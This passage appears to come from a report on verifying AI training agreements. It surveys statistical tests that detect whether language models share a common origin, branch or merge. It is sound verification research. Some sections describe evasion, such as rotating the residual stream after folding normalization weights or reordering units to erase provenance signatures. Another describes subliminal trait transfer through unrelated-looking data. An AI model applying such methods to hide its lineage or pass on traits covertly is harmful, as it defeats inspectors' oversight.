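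Measuring the distance between two models' weights is not enough to show whether they share an origin, because nobody knows in advance how close unrelated models should be. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones.

### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the evidence may contradict. Here it is that the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent:

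H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random. They treat everything else, including the training data and its order, as part of a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into final ones. Two models with independent random initializations therefore count as independent, even if they were trained on the same text. A model and its fine-tuned version are not independent under this definition, and neither are two models trained from the same checkpoint.

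The test produces a p-value, the probability that an independent pair would look at least as closely related as the pair in question. If inspectors flag every pair with a p-value of 0.01 or less, they will wrongly flag one independent pair in a hundred. When the p-value is exact, this rate is mathematically proven rather than estimated.

### Why symmetry makes the p-value exact

In the simplest version of the exact test, the inspector makes 99 copies of the first model and randomly shuffles the hidden units in each, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The inspector then measures how far the original and each shuffled copy are from the second model. If the second model descends from the first, unit 1 in one still corresponds to unit 1 in the other, so the original should be closer than any of the copies. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places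 when they are ranked by distance. If the original is closest, the p-value is therefore 0.01.

This reasoning requires random initialization and training to be symmetric across the hidden units in a layer. Every ordering of the same starting values must be equally likely, and shuffling the units before training must give the same network as shuffling them the same way afterwards. A shuffled copy is then exactly as likely to come out of training as the original.

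Standard initializations have the first symmetry, and common optimizers such as Adam have the second. A method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would lack the second. Zhu and colleagues give a slightly more general proof to cover dropout, which switches off random units during training, but they note that developers now rarely use dropout for language models.

Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions. An inspector who knows how one developer trained a model can compare it with a model from a secretive developer and still trust the false-alarm rate.

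### From matched units to one p-value

Shuffling has a practical drawback. A p-value of one in a million would require about a million shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a calculation that needs no copies:

1. Take the same feedforward layer from both models. Calculate the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model and those of every hidden unit in the other.
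2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Compare this matching with the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value for the layer.
5. Repeat for the other layers and combine the p-values by Fisher's method.

For a layer with *h* hidden units, let dᵢ be the difference between the position of unit *i* and the position of its match. The correlation is

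r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_h²) / (h(h² − 1))

It equals 1 if every unit matches the unit in the same position, and it should be close to 0 for independent models with many units. The next formula turns it into a statistic with a known distribution, Student's t with h − 2 degrees of freedom:

t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

Suppose a layer has six units, and units 1 to 6 of the first model match units 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5 of the second. Only the last two are out of place, each by one position, so the squared differences add up to 2. Then r = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943 and t = 5.66. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.002.

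Six units are too few for the t distribution to be a good approximation. Of the 720 possible orders, only the original and the five that swap two neighbours have a correlation this high, so the true probability is 6/720, or about 0.008. The approximation is much better for real layers, which have thousands of units (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B).

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values from all *L* layers:

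X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For independent models, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Fisher's method lets many weak signals add up to a strong one. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The method requires the layers' p-values to be independent of one another, which they are because shuffling the units in one layer does not affect the matching in any other.

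Zhu and colleagues also ran a version that matches units by their responses to random sequences of tokens instead of by their weights.

### Results on public models

The main experiment covered 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Six were base models trained from scratch, and the rest were fine-tuned from them, sometimes in several stages. They form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, though many of the related pairs are fine-tunes of the same public model by different people.

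The exact test identified all 69 related pairs. The version that uses weights and the version that uses responses both gave every related pair a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, where ordinary computer arithmetic runs out of precision. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. For example, Llama 2 and Amber, which was trained independently, had a p-value of 0.36 on the weights version.

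With p-values spread evenly, about seven of the 141 independent pairs should fall below 0.05 by chance. Inspectors who compared many models would need a much stricter limit. They could use one, because even a limit of one in a trillion would have caught every related pair.

The related models included Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. By the usual formula, that further training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The test still detected the relationship with the strongest result it could give.

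Zhu and colleagues also used the test to establish the origin of Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model leaked from the French company Mistral. Miqu's p-value was again at the limit of precision against Llama 2 70B, but 0.57 against Llama 3.1 70B.

A harder check for false alarms is to compare models that differ in little except their initialization. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset with the same method, but with independent initializations and data orders. They compared the two after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The three versions of the exact test gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so similar training did not make the models look related. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a different weight fingerprint could distinguish models trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random seeds differing.

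The OLMo comparison stopped at less than 1% of the tokens that Llama 2 trained on. This weakens the evidence for the robust test but hardly matters for the exact test, whose false-alarm rate follows from a proof.

### The robust test

A developer can alter a model's weights without changing its outputs, and some alterations would make the exact test miss a real relationship. The robust test therefore ignores the original order of the units and compares two matchings with each other.

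It relies on a common design for feedforward layers, in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. For an input *x*, the layer computes

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where G contains the gate weights, U the up-projection weights and D the outgoing weights. The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the two signals of each unit together. A unit's gate weights and up-projection weights must therefore stay in the same position as each other, wherever that is. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general for changes that preserve the outputs, but they have not proved it.

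The inspector runs both models on the same text, matches their units once by gate signals and once by up-projection signals, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. Suppose the gate signals match the first model's six units, in order, with units 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 4 of the second, while the up-projection signals match them with 3, 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5. The gate matching has a correlation of 0.37 with the original order, which could easily be chance. But the two matchings have a correlation of 0.943 with each other, the same as in the earlier example.

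The symmetry argument no longer gives an exact p-value, because it shows that each matching is random for independent models but not that the two matchings are unrelated to each other. Two units that learned the same function in separately trained models could match on both signals.

In practice this does not seem to happen much. For the 141 independent pairs, the robust test's results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. All 69 related pairs again scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. The two OLMo models scored 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at the four checkpoints. The last figure would count as a match at the conventional limit of 0.05, but one such result among four is not very surprising, and it is still far above the scores of related models. A comparison later in training would have shown whether the low score was the start of a trend.

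Nobody can list every change that preserves a model's outputs, so Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2, replaced one feedforward layer with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained the new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. Even when they tested only the retrained layer, every score was below 10⁻²⁶, and all but one were below 10⁻¹⁷³. The exception was a layer that did not reproduce the original's outputs accurately. These results suggest that the trace is hard to remove from a single layer without damaging the model. The experiment did not test retraining every layer at once.

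The robust test also works on models of different sizes, and on individual parts of a model. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its layers and units. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the smaller model's 28 layers with each of the larger model's 32 and identified the layers Meta had probably kept. They counted any score below 0.0001 as a match, so chance should produce about 0.1 false matches in 896 comparisons. For models without the kind of feedforward layer the test requires, such as GPT-2, they first trained a substitute layer of that kind to imitate the original. Related pairs then scored below 10⁻⁶⁰, and unrelated pairs between 0.36 and 0.77.

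Other researchers have reached similar results by different methods. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) starts with the embeddings, a table with a list of numbers for each token, and calculates the probability that the match between two models' tables arose by chance. The paper reports perfect accuracy on the public benchmark LeaFBench. It also finds the embeddings alone are usually enough to detect a shared origin if nobody has tried to hide it.

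### What a match leaves open

A student model distilled from a teacher counts as independent if it started from its own random weights. This is a choice of definition, and other tests define independence the same way. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ways of detecting descent, treats a distilled student and its teacher as an unrelated pair that a good method should reject.

A match also doesn't show how two models are related. Zhu and colleagues point out that their tests can't distinguish a parent and its descendant from two siblings with a common ancestor. An inspector who finds a match may therefore have two branches, or a seed checkpoint and one of its branches.

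*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that looks for a model's parent by comparing its weights with a database of known base models. The tool downloads only 100–300 megabytes of the weights, instead of about 15 gigabytes for a full 7-billion-weight model. In a test with eight candidate parents, it identified the right one for all 13 models that had a parent among them. It also raised no false alarms in 107 difficult comparisons with the wrong parent. Such tools are useful because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, come with no record of their parentage. But the database would not include a secret seed checkpoint.

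For weight averaging, the most important ambiguity comes from random initialization. Two models that start from the same random weights are not independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, even if they share no training. The tests could therefore match two models that can't usefully be averaged. Permutation alignment could also cause a match. If an engineer reorders the units of one independently trained network to resemble another, their order depends on the other network, and the exact test may detect this dependence.

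### Averaging the two models as a test

An inspector can also average two models and see whether the result works. No source discussed so far proposes the loss barrier as an inspection test, but the idea follows from its definition. A developer needs a low barrier between two models to average them, and separately trained language models don't normally have one.

If the two models have the same architecture, the inspector averages their weights to make a third model and runs all three on the same text. The inspector then subtracts the mean loss of the two original models from the loss of the averaged one. Running all three on a million tokens takes only about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a 7-billion-weight architecture, at about two operations per weight per token.

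The best place to start testing is the midpoint between the two models' weights. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the highest loss between two networks usually lies near it. Their experiments also show why mixtures close to one parent are uninformative. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers, 16 times as wide as usual, from different random seeds. Without alignment, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of the other lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. After alignment, the same mixture was slightly more accurate than the nearer parent.

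The barrier would help an inspector tell whether two models share training or only a random initialization. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) reports that two networks usually need to share around 10% of the whole training run to have a low barrier between them, so two models that match only because of their initial weights would normally have a high one. The table shows how an inspector might read the two results together.

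| Independence test | Barrier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Low | Common, partly trained ancestor |
| Match | High | Same random initialization, a very early split, or branches that moved far apart |
| No match | High | Separate origins, or altered weights |
| No match | Low | Unusual, but possible in very wide networks |

Measuring the barrier might also reveal shared origins that people overlook. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues reported a curved low-loss path between two ResNet-50 image classifiers, but Tian and colleagues note that both had been fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Developers also openly produce pairs of models with a shared origin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the weights of two versions of a language model, one for quick answers and one for longer reasoning, and attributes the success of the mixtures to the lack of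 a significant barrier.

The barrier has no exact p-value, so inspectors would have to choose a cutoff by measuring pairs of models whose history they know. Existing results suggest a wide gap between pairs with and without a shared origin. The barrier was 4.35 for Theus and colleagues' unaligned GPT-2 models. The corresponding figure for Li and colleagues' 1.3-billion-weight branches was about 0.27, although it isn't strictly a barrier because it compares an average of eight branches with the best branch for each domain.

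Altered weights can also undermine this test by raising the barrier between two models that do share an ancestor. Inspectors could align the models before averaging them, but a low barrier would then be weaker evidence of a common ancestor, since alignment can also connect some independent networks. It would still be useful evidence for now, because alignment has not fully connected independent language models, and Kiss and colleagues found large barriers even between aligned double-width ResNet-20s.

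A high barrier does not rule out a joint project either, because the developer may be combining the models in some other way.

### Testing from outputs alone

Inspectors will sometimes be able to query a model but not examine its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites evidence that tests of outputs are much less reliable than tests of weights. One reason is that models can behave alike without being related. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token predictions, Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models differed from each other.

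Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, used 250 fixed prompts to measure the problem. For each prompt, they listed the 20 tokens each model ranked highest at a late layer. They scored the overlap between two models' lists as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Relationship | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 0.39 |
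| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

Models with the same training data but no common ancestor were more alike than models that shared weights. The method is better at narrowing down a list of possible base models. It ranked 33 candidates for each of five models with a known base, and placed the correct base first once and second four times. Wu and colleagues advise against using the method alone as proof.

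*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' outputs and uses p-values to test whether some model in a set of candidates is closer to the suspect model than the others are. The test controls for chance but does not establish common descent, since the closest candidate might just have learned from similar data.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use a model's outputs to test whether it descends from another model, with an exact p-value. The test relies on language models memorizing recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in someone else's training run systematically better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from that run.

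The inspector needs a sample of the original training examples and a record of when each was used to train the original model. The inspector then obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example and calculates the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the training order. An independent model should show no correlation, whatever the data contain. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Comparing each probability with that from an unrelated model removes some of this noise, and doing so reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

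The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, raising their loss on the original training text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

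Extended further training weakens the signal but does not necessarily remove it. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data. The test still detected the order of that first pass with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, although it required 256 million tokens of queries. The method can also work through an interface that returns only text, if the inspector estimates the probabilities from the answers.

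The researchers also found an apparent error in the documentation of a public model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped. It was supposedly trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the test suggested, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that it was trained on the version with duplicates. An inspector could check a developer's declared training records in much the same way.

Like the tests on weights, this one can detect a connection other than a common ancestor. It responds to the order of the training data, so it would presumably identify Pythia models of different sizes as related, because they were trained on the same data in the same order, even though they share no weights. To link two suspected branches to one seed checkpoint, inspectors would therefore have to rule out a shared data order.

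The task is much harder if inspectors have only text that a model wrote. One approach counts the short phrases in the text that also appear in each part of the training data, and tests whether the later parts have more matches. For a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The index of training phrases took 1.4 terabytes.

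The other approach is to retrain the last part of the original run several times with the data in a new order, then check whether the text fits the original model unusually well. Using existing versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a median p-value of about 0.001 from only 640 tokens. But in experiments with much smaller models, the approach failed once the suspect model had trained further on as little as 1% of the amount of data in the original run. Most branches in a split training run would train for much longer than that.

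All these tests of training order depend on records that developers rarely publish, partly because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles in the training data.

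## How long the trace lasts and what a merged model keeps of its parents

Inspectors may not see two branches until each has trained on a lot of new text, or they may find only the averaged model after the developer has deleted the branches. Zhu and colleagues' independence tests still matched Llama 2 with a descendant trained on another 750 billion tokens, so a trace can last through a lot of further training. But that descendant started from a fully trained model, so the result doesn't show how much of the random initialization survives a whole training run. It also doesn't show which of two related models is the parent, or which models went into a merge.

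### Traces of the random initialization

Untrained language models predict some tokens more often than others. In one experiment, *Transformers Are Born Biased* gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the next token they predicted for each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an even spread would give each token 0.002% of the predictions. A GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights predicted a single token 4–10% of the time. Which token this was depended on the random seed, and it stayed the same for short and long inputs. A small model with Llama's architecture had a much weaker bias. Its most frequent prediction made up less than 0.1% of the total, not far above what chance would produce, and changed with the length of the input.

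The bias begins in the feedforward layers. Since relu never gives a negative output, the signals from two unrelated inputs come out with something in common. After one random layer, their expected cosine similarity is 1/π, or about 0.32. Attention strengthens the resemblance by averaging over tokens, which cancels much of what differs between them and keeps what they share. In a simplified model with *T* tokens, the similarity rises to

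T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The random weights determine the shared direction, and the tokens that best match it become the favourites.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, proposed using such biases as a fingerprint. They argue that most earlier methods were easier to pass because researchers tested them on fine-tuned models, which had already acquired many other common features. *Transformers Are Born Biased*, which shares four of their five authors, sets out a version of the test:

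1. Give both models the same random inputs and record the signals in their last hidden layer.
2. For each model, list the positions in that layer with the highest average signals, and keep the positions that appear on both lists.
3. At each of these positions, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' signals across all the inputs.
4. Test whether the correlations are higher than those obtained by putting two tables of random numbers through the same procedure.

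The researchers trained four 12-layer Llama-style models on about 10 billion tokens each, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. The table compares each trained model with its own initial weights and with the initial weights of one other model.

| Seed of the trained model | p-value against its own initialization | p-value against another initialization |
|---|---|---|
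| 42 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 |
| 123 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.34 |
| 1000 | 0.0028 | 0.49 |
| 2000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 |

All four models matched their own initialization at the chosen threshold of 0.01, and none matched the other initialization. However, the p-values depend on random numbers being a good stand-in for unrelated models, so they are not exact in the way Zhu and colleagues' are. The models were also tiny. A 12-layer model of this kind usually has a little over 100 million weights, so each run used less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

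The signal was far stronger between two trained models. When the researchers trained the seed-1000 model further on computer code, its p-value against the earlier version was 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹, and four competing fingerprints failed to detect the relationship. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, trained on up to 1.8 billion further tokens, had p-values of about 10⁻⁴¹ or less. But these comparisons used the trained Llama 2 as the reference, the easier test that Tong and colleagues warned about. They also report that their fingerprint stayed reliable over large-scale pre-training runs.

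A match on this trace alone would say little about split training, since a shared random initialization usually isn't enough for averaging.

### What training erases

A study by Das, Beneventano and colleagues, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), appears to contradict these results. They trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of the random initial weights. They used the resulting spread in test accuracy to measure how much of the initialization's effect remained after training with each method.

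With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this spread. Adam reduced the spread to 4.3 percentage points, and a standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed it.

Das and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the accumulated effect of regularization, including weight decay, more than on the number of epochs. In its simplest form, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Over a whole run, the direct contribution of the initial weights shrinks to about

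e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_K))

If a run takes 500,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.00015 and a decay strength of 0.1, the exponent is −7.5, so about 0.05% of the original values remains.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties of the initialization. Das and colleagues tested whether the size of the initial weights still affected accuracy, while the fingerprint tests were for traces of the particular random numbers. Networks that start with large and small weights can train to the same accuracy while each keeps its units in the order and roles that its initial random numbers favoured. The similar layers in Tian and colleagues' same-seed VGG-16 networks suggest that image classifiers can also keep a trace of their particular random numbers.

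There may still be a real difference between the two kinds of model. Image classifiers usually go through a small dataset hundreds of times, while language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they may have less opportunity to overwrite early choices. But developers usually train language models with Adam-like optimizers and weight decay, both of which made the image classifiers forget faster. Measuring both kinds of memory in the same language models would help settle the question.

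### A signature after long further training

For tracing a seed checkpoint, it is more useful to know how much of a *trained* ancestor survives in its descendants. *Training Leaves Traces* introduces a score for this, the centered residual signature, which doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

Each feedforward part reads from the residual stream through one matrix, W_in, and writes back through another, W_out. Their product, M = W_out W_in, stays the same when an engineer reorders the hidden units. In trained networks, M also tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unrelated models share this feature, so the method removes it:

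R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, *d* is the width of the residual stream and I is the identity matrix. For example, if M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its diagonal entries average −2, and R has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The method calculates the cosine similarity between the remainders of the two models' blocks, pairs the blocks that match best, and averages the similarities of those pairs. Related models should score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

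| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.995 |
| Code Llama | 0.336 |
| Highest of seven independently trained models | 0.0004 |

The paper attributes Code Llama's low score to extensive further pre-training, whereas the other two descendants had only comparatively light fine-tuning. If the changes in Code Llama's signature were unrelated to the original, a cosine of 0.336 would mean that they were about 2.8 times as large as the part inherited from Llama 2. The score is still more than 800 times the highest score of an unrelated model.

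Inspectors comparing two branches without the seed checkpoint would see a weaker signal. If each branch scores 0.336 against the checkpoint and the two branches changed in unrelated ways, their score against each other would be about 0.336 × 0.336, or 0.11. That is still far above 0.0004, but another long period of training could reduce it much further.

The method classifies two models as related if their score exceeds that of every unrelated model in a reference set. With seven unrelated models, the p-value can't be lower than one in eight, however large the gap in scores. Zhu and colleagues' exact test doesn't need such a reference set.

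A determined developer could also try to erase the signature. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that, in a small test network, an algorithm could lower the score to the level of an unrelated model while raising the loss by 1.5%. Getting reliably below that level raised the loss by 12%. Rotating the residual stream would also destroy the signature. The paper argues that this would change the outputs of models such as Llama, because their normalization steps multiply each coordinate of the stream by a learned number. But an engineer can first move those numbers into the weights of the next layer, where they have the same effect, and then rotate the stream without changing the outputs. The file's normalization weights would then all be exactly one, which might make an inspector suspicious.

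### Telling a parent from a sibling

Swapping the two models leaves the centered residual score unchanged, so the score can't show which came first. An inspector may need to know whether a file is the seed checkpoint or another branch, especially if the developer has declared the wrong file as the seed.

MoTHer, a method by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, connects models whose weights are close together. It then decides which model in each connected pair is the parent by using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested MoTHer on 176 public language models from 16 families. The kurtosis rule identified the parent in 74.4% of known parent–child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The full method found the base model in only three of the 16 families.

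Li, Zeng and colleagues do better by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Fine-tuning runs from one parent usually change the weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are almost at right angles. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child overlap, because the direction to the other child also leads partly back towards the parent.

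Suppose models have only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and two children at (3, 0) and (0, 4). From the parent, the cosine between the directions to the children is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are (−3, 0) and (−3, 4), with a cosine of 9/15, or 0.6. In general, let ρ be the cosine seen from the parent and λ the length of the first child's change divided by the length of the second's. The cosine seen from the first child is

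(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

This is larger than ρ whenever ρ is less than λ/2. The rule can therefore fail if the two children changed in similar ways, or if the child in question moved much less than the witness. In practice the gap was usually wide, with an average cosine of 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children.

This method identified the parent in 95.3% of cases with one witness and 99.4% with every available witness. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the base model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent–child pairs from siblings was harder: the method got 82.4% right, averaged over the two kinds of pair, and needed a cutoff learned from other families. The results also depend on the parentage published on Hugging Face being correct, and most of the children were direct fine-tunes of a public base model. Long pre-training branches might move in more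 similar directions, particularly if they trained on similar text.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a model family tree without looking at the weights. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, measures the probabilities that each model gives to examples from every fine-tuning task in the family. Training on a task raises the probabilities of that task's examples, and later descendants inherit part of the increase. A child should therefore differ from its parent on one task and from its grandparent on two.

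For each possible parent and child, the method takes the largest increase in log-probability and subtracts the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. If the log-probabilities rise by 0.8 for mathematics and 0.02 for translation, and nothing falls, the score is 0.78. If both rise substantially, say by 0.8 and 0.5, the score falls to 0.3, which suggests a missing generation. An exact algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

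Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees with seven or nine models each. The method found the correct parent for 74.0% of models when it used the original training examples, and for 55.8% when it used similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would have been right about one time in six or eight. In the main tests, the inspector also had to know the base model and the full list of tasks, and no intermediate model could be missing. Using distances between weights instead, Ogawa and colleagues recovered every connection, though not its direction. An inspector with access to the weights would therefore do better to start with those distances.

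| Method | Evidence | Correct parent found | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer's kurtosis rule | Weights of two models | 74.4% | 50% |
| Witness Overlap | Weights of three models | 95.3% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge, original examples | Probabilities | 74.0% | 12.5–17% |
| TRACE-Edge, new examples | Probabilities | 55.8% | 12.5–17% |

In the first two rows, the choice is between two models already known to be parent and child, whereas TRACE-Edge has to choose among all the other models in the tree.

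### Working out the recipe of a merge

If inspectors hold a merged model and its possible parents, they can often work out how much each parent contributed. *modelDNA* does so from a sample of the weights:

1. Sample about half a million numbers from each large weight matrix, using exactly the same positions in every model.
2. Subtract the weights of the common base model from those of the merge and each candidate parent. What remains is how far each has moved from the base.
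3. Find the mixture of the parents' changes that best reproduces the merged model's change. The shares of the parents and the base must add up to one.
4. Compare the remaining error with the error from the best single parent. The tool reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of that error.
5. Repeat the calculation for separate layers, since some recipes use different shares in different layers.

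Suppose two weights are (10, 10) in the base model, (14, 10) in branch A, (10, 12) in branch B and (12, 11) in the merge. Subtracting the base gives changes of (4, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (2, 1) for the merge, so each branch must have contributed half. Without the subtraction, the parents of real merged models look almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so small errors can completely change the estimated shares.

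The 30% requirement exists because adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little. By the paper's estimates, a model that is only a sibling of one candidate reaches about 25%, a merge with later fine-tuning about 40%, and an exact merge nearly 100%. The margin between a sibling and a fine-tuned merge is therefore narrow.

The paper tests the method on three public models with a documented origin.

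| Model | Documented origin | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | Shares by layer correlate with the recipe at 0.999 (attention) and 0.970 (feedforward) | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

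The estimates are very close, but three models are too few to give an error rate. For Monarch-7B, the tool estimated the shares correctly but did not classify the model as a merge. The model's recipe randomly discarded some of the parents' changes, and this noise kept the improvement in fit at 22%, below the required 30%. Two of the parents were also very similar, which makes it hard to separate their contributions.

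A missing parent is a more serious problem. When the candidates for AlphaMonarch-7B included its grandparents but not its parent Monarch-7B, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. It correctly reported no merge, but the share reflected distant ancestry, not the merge recipe. The method also rejects merges that change the number of layers, can't detect distillation, and fails if someone has reordered or rotated the weights.

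The tool's ordinary scan flags a possible merge only when a model resembles parents from different families. Branches of one seed checkpoint all belong to the same family, so the scan would miss merges between them, which matter most here. To detect such a merge, an inspector would have to suspect it already and supply the branches.

### When the branches are gone

No one can recover the branches from a plain average alone, because many different branches could produce the same average. An averaged weight of 0.4 could come from 0.2 and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, or any other pair with the same mean. The average of ten branches is also an ordinary set of weights, and nothing in the arithmetic marks it as a merge. Branch-Train-MiX is an exception because it keeps each branch's feedforward parts side by side.

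The seed checkpoint should be easier to detect in the merge than in any single branch. If *k* branches move equally far from the checkpoint in unrelated directions, their changes largely cancel, and the average is 1/√k as far away as each branch, or 32% of the distance for ten branches. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested merges of two descendants of the same base model. With one witness, their method identified the base as the ancestor in about 96–97% of cases, but it did not recover the models that went into the merge.

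These tests only work if inspectors have the seed checkpoint. MoTHer, Witness Overlap and TRACE-Edge arrange the models they are given, and *modelDNA* compares a model with known candidates. None of them reconstructs a missing ancestor. If inspectors gave Witness Overlap only a set of branches, it would still identify one of them as the base, because it chooses the model with the lowest average cosine. The scores might at least provide a warning, because three branches that moved equally far in unrelated directions would all have cosines of about 0.5, whereas a real parent's would usually be close to 0.

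Inspectors who had several branches could average them to estimate the missing checkpoint, but any change common to all the branches would remain in the estimate. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in 2024 that a base model's weights can be recovered more exactly from several models fine-tuned from it with small adapters. Their method relies on each model differing from the base by a low-rank correction, like the product BA in HeteroFusion. Branches that retrain all their weights on billions of tokens don't meet this condition.

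### Traces in behaviour

A model's outputs may also carry a trace of its starting point. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that they could tell models apart by their text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Inspectors could use this to recognise a particular model, but not to link two branches that have since trained separately.

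Subliminal learning could provide such a link. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

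The fixed-gradient formula used earlier to explain averaging helps to show why. Suppose the student still has the shared starting weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change δ. For some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by *g* · δ, where *g* is the gradient. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η(g · δ)g. The product of this change with δ is

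η(g · δ)²

which is never negative. The step therefore can't take the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and normally takes it some way towards it. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the argument no longer applies.

An inspector could in principle give one suspected branch an unusual trait, have it generate neutral data, fine-tune the other branch on those data and check whether the trait appears. This might be useful if a company allowed outsiders to fine-tune a model but not to download its weights. But the argument depends on teacher and student still being close together. Two branches may have moved far apart, so a failed transfer would not rule out a common ancestor. A successful transfer might reflect only a shared random initialization, and the test would not cover a student distilled into fresh random weights.

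## What common ancestry does and does not show about coordination

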